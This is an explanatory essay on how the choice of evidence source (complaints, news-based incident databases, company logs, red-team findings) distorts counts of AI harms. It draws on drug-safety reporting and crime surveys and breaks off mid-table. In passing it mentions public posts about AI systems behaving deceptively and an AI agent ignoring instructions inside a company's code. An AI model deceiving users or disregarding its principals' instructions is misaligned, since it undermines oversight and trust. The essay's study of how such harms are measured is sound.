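# How the choice of evidence source skews which AI harms are noticed and counted

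## How a harm becomes a number in a dataset

AI systems injure people, cost them money, leak their secrets and mislead them, but no authority keeps a complete register of these harms. Evidence of how often they happen comes from partial records: user complaints, databases compiled from news stories, AI companies' logs, and the findings of testers paid by companies and institutes to make systems fail. Each source captures some kinds of harm far more readily than others, so rankings of AI harms and trends in them depend partly on where the records came from.

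In June 2026 a Tesla with an automated driving feature in use drove into a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported the death and the federal investigation that followed. Such a crash can enter the statistics in several ways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires the manufacturers on its list to report a fatal crash within five days of learning about it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency also searches police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that the companies should have reported.

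*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a credit model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. Nobody who loses out has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the harm to these applicants never enters a dataset.

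### Who makes the records, and why

User reports come from people harmed by a system, or their relatives, who want redress or want to warn others. In October 2026, for instance, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on Tesla's robotaxis after a petitioner sent links to three videos, alleging that the cars exceed the speed limit in school zones. People who go to this trouble are not typical users. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered public posts on X about AI systems behaving deceptively, notes that such posts are likely to come from people who have the technical knowledge to recognise odd behaviour, something dramatic to show, an X account, and no employer who forbids them to share the transcript.

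Researchers and public bodies build databases of AI incidents from news reports so that AI developers can learn from failures, as the aviation industry does. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Volunteers submit articles to the AIID and editors vet them, while the AIM, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software to sort the news automatically. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the AIM. Nearly every entry began as a news story, so the databases reflect what the press chooses to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

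AI companies log conversations and the actions of their software agents to run, repair and police the service. The great advantage of these logs is that they contain the millions of uneventful uses as well as the bad ones. Outsiders mostly see only what a company discloses, by law or by choice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that published figures depend on how much a company invests in detection, and that they mix harms that may have happened with harms the company prevented, for example by banning accounts.

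Red-teaming is the attempt to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour so that its developer can fix the flaw before somebody exploits it. A red-team finding is evidence that a system can do harm under pressure, but it doesn't show whether anyone has been harmed or how often ordinary users run into the same flaw. Developers do a good deal of this testing internally, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that they rarely publish results on a common set of tests that would let outsiders compare models.

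These groups know about different events, so the sources do not simply repeat each other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US reporting systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten other systems contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and extra detail on another 7%. No source on AI harms is known to come close to 91% coverage.

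### What a count is made of

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Databases differ on the "nearly". The AIID includes near harms, and one of its early entries concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The OECD reserves the word "incident" for events that led to actual harm, whether to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. In OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the potential dangers go under a separate heading, AI hazards: events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The robotaxi file is a hazard by that standard, since it lists no crashes and no injuries, while an AIID editor could follow the red-light precedent and call it an incident. (Wei and Heim use "hazard" in yet another way, for a condition of the system itself, and call an event that could have done harm but did not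 a near miss.)

It is also not obvious what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials falsely accuse families of fraud. Many children went into foster care, and the government fell. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the AIID's own editors ask whether this is a single event or one incident per family, and admit that it is hard to say when it began or ended. The database has one entry for it, so the number of entries does not show how many people were harmed.

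Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened: conversations held, loan applications scored, miles driven. Harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. Inclusion probability is the chance that a harm of a given type ends up in a given source. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count conflates all three, which one can write as an identity:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

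Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of real cases, and the last factor is the share of those cases that somebody recorded. This is true almost by definition, but it helps prevent many careless readings of the data. According to Stanford HAI's report, the AIID's yearly total rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That rise alone doesn't show which factors changed. A 55% increase in AI use, in harm per use, or in the likelihood that journalists and volunteers report a given case would produce it if the other two factors stayed the same. If use doubled and reporting habits didn't change, the same rise would mean that the harm rate fell by 22%.

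Self-driving cars are a rare case with figures for both harm and exposure. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in NHTSA's files on cars whose system does all the driving. They estimated that these cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Recorded crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4. They extrapolated the mileage from industry statements because NHTSA does not collect it. The agency regards its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not as a measure of safety performance.

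That calculation assumes that the chance of a crash being counted stayed constant, which is not quite true. In June 2025 NHTSA narrowed the rules, dropping some minor crashes and largely ending the requirement that several companies report the same crash. If the true rate had stayed level, this change would have to have removed about 740 crashes from roughly half a year of reports. That seems like a lot for a change affecting minor crashes and duplicate reports, so the rate probably did fall, though perhaps by less than the difference between the two figures.

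The identity also shows why a trend in one harm is usually safer than a ranking of several. Dividing this year's count by last year's cancels the inclusion probability, as long as it has not changed. If we instead divide the count for crashes by the count for credit refusals, both inclusion probabilities remain in the result, and they may differ by a factor of hundreds. The trend also becomes unreliable if the inclusion probability changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing drifts in the AIID: public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. It states a suspicion, without a measurement, that the second drift heavily dominates.

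### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues break the inclusion probability into six filters, all of which a harm must pass to get a row in a public database.

Before a harm can be counted, someone has to notice it. Harm from a skewed credit model tends to go unnoticed, because the skew appears only when someone compares refusals across groups of applicants. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has given up its main legal reason for making that comparison. Its new rule, effective 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group disproportionately. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A scoring model can produce lopsided refusals without leaving much evidence of anyone's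 intent. The bureau argues that the credit statute never allowed the effects test, while a former official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* expects big banks and tech firms to take the new rule as an invitation to discriminate.

Slow harms are also hard to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, observes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. All of its records come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contains a child's own account.

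Next, someone has to attribute the harm to an AI failure. Many cars now have driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. If such a car sends little data back to its maker, and the driver does not mention after a crash that the assistance was on, the crash may look like any other. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its data omit some crashes for this reason, and that a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

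Recording means that a record is created and survives. Paeth and colleagues point out that a system's logs may not capture the relevant inputs and outputs, and that someone may corrupt or destroy them. Language models add a difficulty because their output depends on the text the user or the surrounding software supplied at the time. If nobody saved that text, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

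Disclosure requires the record to reach a person who will report it. A programmer who watches an AI agent ignore instructions inside a company's private code has the transcript but is often bound by a confidentiality agreement. Governments withhold information too. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons.

The report then has to enter the database, a step called capture. A story in a small regional newspaper can be missed here because most contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit what they happen to read.

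The last filter is scope, meaning whether the report fits the database's definitions. For example, if another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the 2025 rules no longer require the robotaxi's operator to report it. The count now leaves out a crash it would have included before.

These six steps apply to public databases. A company can keep its own log without journalists or volunteers, so disclosure and capture matter only when an outsider wants to see its contents.

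Mengesha and colleagues class harms by how likely they are to be included in a dataset. The high class holds acute, dramatic, novel harms that plainly involve AI and affect consumers, especially when the victims are vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking and the sector is regulated or fashionable. Their examples are a fatal autonomous-vehicle collision that a regulator investigates and a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. The moderate class holds harms that people can detect and record but that can drop out at the attribution or disclosure stage, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through litigation, or incidents that academic surveys find and the media do not. The low class, which includes the postcode model, holds slow, diffuse and systemic harms to marginalised or remote people, in unregulated fields where institutions keep few records and have reasons to stay quiet.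 The classes are judgements and have no numbers attached. They have little to do with severity, so a harm that ruins thousands of people can still be in the low class.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that delivery robots injure 1,000 pedestrians in a year and a credit model wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Each robot injury has a 0.9 probability of passing each filter. The credit refusals are less likely to pass.

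| Filter | Robot injuries: chance of passing | Cases left | Credit refusals: chance of passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.9 | 810 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 729 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Disclosure | 0.9 | 656 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 590 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 531 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Of 1,000 real cases of each harm, the database ends up with about 531 robot injuries and about one credit refusal. Even robot injuries, which are easier to record, lose nearly half their cases. Fixing any one filter would recover few credit refusals. If all of them passed the disclosure filter, which excludes the most of the six, the database would still hold only 12.

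Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one is measured only among cases that passed the earlier filters. Analysts rarely have such figures. More often they have averages over all cases, and multiplying those assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make a case more likely to pass the next. In practice, the filters are correlated. A victim with a lawyer, for example, is more likely to find out what happened, blame the software, keep the paperwork and interest a reporter.

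Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants are of this kind and have a 0.9 probability of passing each of the six filters, while the other 900 have probabilities low enough to keep all six averages unchanged. The database would then receive about 53 records instead of one, nearly all of them about the well-connected 100. A researcher who studied those records would learn mostly about refused applicants with lawyers. Multiplying the six probabilities also assumes that a harm has only one path into the database, but the Texas crash had at least three.

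### Missing, surplus and mislabelled cases

People often say "the data are incomplete" when they mean any of three errors, which push a count in different directions.

The filters make a count too low by removing cases, but false and duplicate cases can make it too high. Manufacturers have to notify NHTSA of alleged crashes before anyone has verified them, and the public files can contain several reports of one collision when there is too little information to match them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled several incident collections without removing the overlaps, so one event could contribute more than one record. News databases also contain composite narratives, which describe a pattern or a risk rather than one event. In a count of chatbot conversations about self-harm, two such entries accounted for almost all of an apparent ten-thousandfold rise. The identity above covers only genuine,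 distinct cases, so a raw total is that product plus any false and duplicate entries.

Misclassification can move cases from one category to another without changing the total. Companies reporting crashes to NHTSA have sometimes listed driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse, which can distort comparisons of the two technologies' safety. Careful readers also disagree about how to classify cases. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to judge whether AIID entries matched a question about autonomous-vehicle injuries. Their average agreement was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With only three raters, that figure is rough, but Paeth and colleagues also found over years of annotation that better definitions and examples reduce disagreement without eliminating it.

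The errors need separate corrections. Deleting every duplicate from a database, for example, does not add the missing credit refusals. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is surely right for the credit refusals, since a few duplicates would still leave the count far below 1,000. It is less safe for harms that nearly everyone reports. If each of the 531 robot injuries appeared twice, the database would show 1,062, more than actually happened.

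## What drug safety learned about volunteered reports

The US drug regulator holds reports of suspected side effects going back to 1969. These reports are volunteered, meaning that someone chose to send them in rather than being asked by a researcher surveying a sample of patients. Researchers have spent decades working out what such reports leave out. Complaints about AI are mostly volunteered too, but researchers have measured the resulting gaps far better for drugs than for AI.

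Regulators rely on volunteered reports because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) describes a vaccine trial with 20,000 people in each group. If a medical problem normally affects one person in 10,000, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if the vaccine made the problem about seven times as common. Reactions this rare come to light only after millions of people have had the product.

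### How a reaction gets reported

A patient who develops a rash after starting a new tablet can tell her doctor, who may or may not report it, or she can report it herself to the manufacturer or the regulator. In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used to process about 6 million a year in seven separate databases covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. The agency launched a single replacement in March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. Patients and most clinicians report voluntarily, but the law requires manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive and health workers to report certain events after vaccination.

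People who report a drug reaction don't have to show that the drug caused it. A suspicion is enough, because the aim is to catch new dangers early. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that these systems exist to pick up "early signals" and not necessarily to collect every reaction. Reports based on suspicion include many coincidences. If a million older people receive a vaccine, some will have a heart attack the following week that the vaccine didn't cause, and some of their doctors will report it.

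The files also have no denominator. People do not report taking a drug without harm, so the reports do not show how many people took it. The FDA warns readers not to use the number of reports to judge how likely a side effect is. Researchers can sometimes find a denominator elsewhere, such as the number of doses shipped, but Miller, McNeil and colleagues point out in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that researchers generally have to request that figure from each manufacturer. Even then, dividing reports by doses gives only a reporting rate, which is the harm rate multiplied by the inclusion probability.

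### How much goes missing

Measuring under-reporting requires a second count that does not depend on volunteers. For example, a researcher might search hospital records for a reaction, then check how many of those cases the regulator knows about. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies of this type from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had never reached the reporting system.

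The share of reactions that went unreported varied between studies, from 82% to 98% in the middle half, though people often quote the 94% as if it were a constant. That means between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported, a ninefold difference. An analyst who assumed that 6% were reported, and so multiplied every count by 17, would be wrong by a factor of three at either end of that range. The estimate is also 20 years old. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, suspect that most of the older studies are out of date, because reporting duties have changed and the number of reports has grown.

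Still, some older results suggest that even severe reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Patients often end up in burn units, and doctors are very unlikely to think the condition too trivial to report. Yet Canada's reporting programme received only 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. For *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues contacted 22 burn centres, and 14 of them reported a total of 250 cases. On that count, 10% of cases had reached the programme, and the real share must be lower if any patients were treated elsewhere.

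National hospital records implied a lower reporting rate. They held 4,349 cases under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions, and Mittmann and colleagues estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis. The 25 reports amount to 4% of that estimate. This figure depends heavily on the 15.5%, but if the true proportion were half as large, the programme would still have received reports of only 7% of cases.

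A far more extreme figure comes from two brands of eye drops. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, work for the manufacturer. They compared its volunteered reports with active surveillance, in which staff phoned patients and asked about side effects. Among 246 Peruvian patients using a glaucoma drop, the calls turned up 94 reactions in 60 days. Elsewhere in Latin America the company had sold about 195 million daily doses over five and a half years and received 75 volunteered reports. Per dose, that is 0.006% of the rate in the phone survey, or roughly one report for every 17,000 reactions. (The paper calls this an "underreporting ratio", but it is the share that did get reported.)

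This number is not comparable to the 94%. The callers asked directly about symptoms, every reaction they found was mild, and nobody knows how many of the bottles sold went unused. The study is more useful for showing which reactions people volunteer. Patients and doctors mostly did not report the stinging they expected from the glaucoma drop. Eye irritation made up 81% of the reactions found by phone but only 25% of those volunteered. By the study's counts, any other reaction was about 12 times as likely as eye irritation to be reported. Reactions that the product information did not mention made up 3 of the 94 reactions found by phone and 19 of the 75 volunteered.

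### Whether severity guarantees a report

The best evidence on severity comes from vaccines, because the United States has two ways of counting the same events. Anyone can report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the electronic health records of several large healthcare organisations, so it can pick up a diagnosis after vaccination even if nobody reports it. Miller and colleagues divided the VAERS reporting rate by the Datalink rate to estimate what share of cases reached VAERS. Rosenthal and Chen had made the first such estimates in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (1995), by comparing reports with controlled studies. The table combines results from several studies.

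| Event | Vaccine | Estimated share reaching VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds into itself | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction | 2009 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Anaphylaxis | Six other vaccines | 13–27% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64% |
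| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2009 pandemic flu | 15–55% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% |
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |

Severity clearly matters, since VAERS captured a much larger share of every serious event in the table than of the rash. But it leaves a lot of the variation unexplained. Anaphylaxis is equally frightening after any injection, yet VAERS captured 76% of cases after the pandemic flu vaccine and 13% after the ordinary flu vaccine. Some of the estimates are also fragile. The 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the HPV vaccine is based on a single case in the Datalink, and a second case would have halved it.

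British data give an even wider spread. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared hospital records with Yellow Cards, the UK's volunteered reports, for 20 types of reaction that had put people in hospital. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. Ratios above 100% mean the hospital records cannot have been complete either. Deaths were generally reported more fully than other cases, but for at least one type of reaction, doctors sent in Yellow Cards for very few of the deaths recorded in hospital files.

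Reporting also varies by setting. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir could compare, the median rate of under-reporting fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for more serious ones, but in the hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. Reporting rates were higher in the Australian hospital studies reviewed in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022). Staff at one centre reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions, but across several hospitals only 44% of 222 cases of anaphylaxis after antimicrobial drugs reached even the hospital's own reporting system.

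Because the gaps vary this much, no single multiplier can correct the counts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that people on social media multiply VAERS reports by 100, citing a 2010 remark that fewer than 1% of vaccine reactions get reported. That remark covered mild reactions such as sore arms and redness. For paralytic polio the right multiplier would be about 1.5, so multiplying by 100 would make the number of cases nearly 70 times too high, even before excluding those that followed vaccination by coincidence.

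### Who writes in, and who stays silent

In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of physicians said they did not report a reaction because it was already well known, 71% because it was too trivial and 66% because they were unsure the drug had caused it. Serious, previously unknown reactions to new drugs were the most likely to be reported, at 81%. Voluntary reports are therefore useful for finding new dangers but very unreliable for counting known ones. The reporter's profession also affects which reactions are reported. In a Dutch study, pharmacists reported skin and eye problems, while doctors tended to report heart, liver and psychiatric ones.

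Patients have different reasons for not reporting side effects. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. The most common reason, found in ten of them, was not knowing that the reaction was a side effect or that patients could report it. Other patients believed that only safe drugs reach the market, found the process too much trouble, or thought that reporting was the doctor's job. Better-educated people were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education, and individual studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. The evidence on age was contradictory.

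This research also depends on people choosing to respond, and those who ignore questionnaires about side effects probably ignore reporting forms too. The largest of the 13 surveys, with 4,981 participants, had a response rate of 6%, and none of the studies described the people who did not respond.

Patients tend to describe how a reaction affected their daily lives, while clinicians supply more objective medical detail. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) found that in German reports about children, 79% of physicians' reports were serious, against 53% of consumers'. "Serious" is a legal term that covers death, danger to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects, so a headache bad enough to keep someone off work may not qualify. Some of the gap therefore reflects the definition rather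 than how much the patient suffered.

### When reports rise but the risk does not

A change in who reports, or in what they must report, can move the total without any change in the drugs. In Germany, Dubrall and colleagues found that the number of reports per 10,000 patients with a prescription rose from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, just after a European rule came fully into force that required companies to forward non-serious reports to the EU's central database. The rate of serious reports stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 from 2012 to 2020, and nearly all the growth came from non-serious reports by consumers.

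Other explanations fit less well. German consumers had been able to report online since 2009, and package leaflets had invited them to report since 2013, but neither would produce a sudden doubling in 2018. The route for reports did change that year, as companies took over from German authorities in forwarding them. In Leitzen and colleagues' data on children, the authorities forwarded 86% of reports in the years to 2017 but only 26% in 2018.

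Lawsuits are also suspected of prompting reports. A law firm looking for clients may lead people to report an injury, and lawyers can send in reports themselves. The German data on children suggest that lawyers there rarely did, since consumers sent all but nine of the 2,546 reports that came only from people outside the health professions. This is weak evidence about the United States, where mass claims against drug companies are more common, and the data would not show whether a consumer reported on a lawyer's advice.

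The Weber effect is a supposed pattern in which reports of a drug's adverse reactions climb for about two years after approval, then fall quickly as the novelty wears off. Part of the early rise may come from deliberate prompting. In Japan, company representatives visit health professionals every two to four weeks during an initial six-month monitoring period, so *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* examined whether reports peaked during that period or afterwards.

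Many drugs do not show the Weber effect, so analysts cannot simply allow for it. *Diverging Safety Signals* (2025) looked for it in EU reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and found it for one. *Comparison of Hemorrhagic Risk between Prasugrel and Clopidogrel* tracked reports of bleeding in people taking prasugrel, which prevents blood clots. Reports in the US database rose from 227 in one two-year period to 305 in the next. In Japan they rose from 130 to 173, even though the second period was shorter. These are raw counts, so if sales grew faster than reports, reports per patient may have fallen as the Weber effect predicts.

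When reports do peak soon after a drug's launch and then decline, the reactions themselves may have become less frequent. A Japanese company followed all patients taking iguratimod, so its count did not depend on volunteered reports, and reactions were still most frequent just after the launch. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* attributes the later decline to the company's warnings and other precautions. If so, patients did become safer. Some researchers also use the term "Weber effect" so loosely that it would cover almost any rise and fall in reports. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect" in reports that peaked in 2019, decades after doctors began using the drug.

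Notoriety bias is a rise in reports of a known problem after publicity, without a rise in the problem itself. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* distinguishes it from the ripple effect, in which attention to one drug also increases reports about similar drugs. The 2009 pandemic flu vaccine provides some evidence that attention increases reporting. Health officials promoted VAERS heavily that year, and Miller and colleagues suggest this may explain why it captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the vaccine.

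The Covid-19 vaccines are a more dramatic example. A study cited by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990 came in 2021. Reports of sunburn and toothache also rose sharply, which shows that a steep rise in reports does not prove harm. These reports don't show how much of the overall rise came from publicity, because exposure also rose enormously that year, and more vaccinated people means more coincidental toothaches.

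Publicity may also do little to increase reporting. In 2009 US officials worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which had caused alarm after a swine flu vaccine in 1976. VAERS still captured only about 22% of cases in the main analysis, not much better than the 12% for a later seasonal vaccine. The share was 55% among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may explain the higher figure. That figure is based on five reports, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a duty to report working better than an appeal.

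### Comparing shares instead of counts

Since the counts have no denominator, drug-safety analysts often ask a different question: does this event make up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others? This is disproportionality analysis. Its commonest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that name the event) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports that name the event)

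Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a drug, and 30 of them name liver failure. Of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 name it. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3. A common rule treats a result as a signal worth investigating if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the difference, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 39, so the result qualifies.

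The method is attractive because a lot of under-reporting cancels out. If doctors report only one in twenty of this drug's reactions, whatever the reaction, the 30 and the 1,000 shrink by the same proportion and the drug's share remains 3%. The number of people taking the drug cancels in the same way. The method can also cope with an event that people dislike reporting. If embarrassment halves the reports of that event for every drug, the figures become 15 of 985 and 500 of 99,500, and the PRR is still 3.0.

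A reporting habit specific to one drug and one event does not cancel out, and publicity creates this kind of habit. The table shows what happens if a television report about the drug and liver failure brings in 30 extra reports while the risk stays the same. It also shows masking, in which many reports about another product hide a signal.

| Situation | The drug | Other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
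| Starting point | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.0%) | 3.0 |
| Publicity adds 30 reports about the drug | 60 of 1,030 (5.8%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.0%) | 5.8 |
| Another drug adds 4,000 reports of the event | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 5,000 of 104,000 (4.8%) | 0.62 |

In the second row, the drug looks almost twice as suspicious as before. Publicity can also create a signal where there was none. If the drug had started with 10 reports of liver failure in 1,000, its PRR would have been 1, which means no signal. Fifteen extra reports of liver failure would raise the PRR to about 2.5, and the drug would cross all three thresholds.

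In the last row the drug is just as dangerous as it was at the start, but it now appears to cause less liver failure than average. This masking follows from the arithmetic, but how often it matters in practice depends on how unevenly reports are distributed in the database. This example is severe because the second drug produces four times as many liver reports as all the others had combined. An analyst who notices the second drug's effect can remove it from the comparison group and recover the PRR of 3. In VAERS, where one year supplied nearly half the reports, the choice of comparison group could easily change the result.

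Small numbers make the ratio still less stable. González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, used the PRR to test an HPV vaccine that had 11 reports of the syndrome among 14,367 in total. Another 11 reports would have almost doubled the result. Some analysts therefore use empirical Bayes methods, which compare the observed number of reports with the number expected if the event were equally common in reports for every product. In the liver example, 30 reports were observed and about 10 were expected. When the counts are low, these methods pull the ratio towards 1, so a handful of reports is less likely to cause an alarm. They don't correct for publicity, because they treat 30 reports prompted by television the same as 30 spontaneous ones.

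The PRR can mislead in two other ways. If a drug triples the rate of every reaction, liver failure remains 3% of its reports and the ratio doesn't change. If two products go to different groups of people, the ratio may reflect differences between the groups. Heart attacks will make up a larger share of reports for a shingles vaccine than for a measles vaccine because older adults get the shingles vaccine and children get the measles one. Regulators therefore treat a high PRR as grounds for a proper study, not as a measurement of risk.

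### What carries over to AI

The preference for reporting new and startling events should carry over to AI almost unchanged. Hardly anyone would report a chatbot for inventing a reference, just as hardly anyone reports an eye drop for stinging, because the failure is common and users expect it. Volunteered reports will therefore reveal more about unfamiliar failures than about routine ones, and reports of chatbot harm may multiply after a widely publicised death even if the harm has not become more frequent.

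Disproportionality analysis could also be applied to AI, at least to find problems. An analyst could compare the share of complaints about one chatbot that mention self-harm with the share for its competitors, without knowing how many people use any of them. But masking is more likely when a few products dominate the market. If one chatbot receives most of the complaints about self-harm, those complaints are included in the comparison group for every smaller rival and can make all of them look safe.

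The method also depends on identifying the product in each report, which is harder for AI than for drugs. A tablet of a given brand and strength contains the same active ingredient from month to month, but an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot, or change its instructions, without changing the name or telling users. A year of complaints about one chatbot may therefore concern several different systems, and combining them could hide a dangerous version that ran for two weeks. AI reporting systems modelled on drug safety would need to record the version and the date, which users often cannot supply.

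Exposure is also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug researchers can at least start from the number of doses sold. The number of AI conversations is a poorer measure, because one may last a minute and another may run for months, and the companies hold the figures. Most AI users also have no one like a doctor, who sees many patients on the same drug, has some training in side effects and may recognise a pattern that no single patient could see.

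Patients also know that they took a drug, whereas the applicants turned down by the credit model in Mengesha and colleagues' example may not know that software made the decision, so no campaign to encourage reporting would reach them. Drug researchers could estimate under-reporting because hospitals recorded many reactions whether or not anyone told the regulator. Most AI harms have no such second record, so nobody can yet say whether volunteered reports capture two-thirds of cases, as with paralytic polio, or one in many thousands, as with irritated eyes.

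## What crime statistics learned from comparing police records with victim surveys

Drug researchers could look for unreported reactions in hospital files. Most crimes leave no second record of that kind, so in the 1960s criminologists set out to create one by asking random samples of people whether they had been victims of crime.

The encyclopedia entry *Statistics* dates complaints about official crime figures to the nineteenth century, when critics objected that court and prison counts left out crimes that nobody had detected, reported or recorded. Criminologists call these the dark figure. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) defines it as occurrences that count as crime "by some criteria" but do not appear in the statistics. What belongs to the dark figure therefore depends on who decides what is a crime. For example, a victim might count a shove outside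 a pub when a police officer might not.

Police records alone cannot show the size of the dark figure of unrecorded crime, and like drug reports, they can rise when only the reporting has changed. A survey avoids this because interviewers ask everyone in the sample the same questions, including people who never went to the police. *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (Biderman, 1967) describes early attempts for the US National Crime Commission, made through a national survey and closer studies of three cities.

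The United States made its victim survey, which became the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), permanent in 1973. According to the Office of Justice Programs, interviewers at one stage visited nearly 132,000 people twice a year for three years, each time asking about the previous six months. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has data going back to 1981.

### Which crimes reach the police

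Both surveys also ask victims whether the police came to know about the crime, which gives a reporting rate for each type of crime. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the most recent American rates. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) puts the overall rate there at 36%, excluding fraud and computer misuse. The British rates by type in the table are older and come from *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models Using Police Recorded Crime* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023).

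| Crime | US, 2023 | US, 2024 | England and Wales, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 90% |
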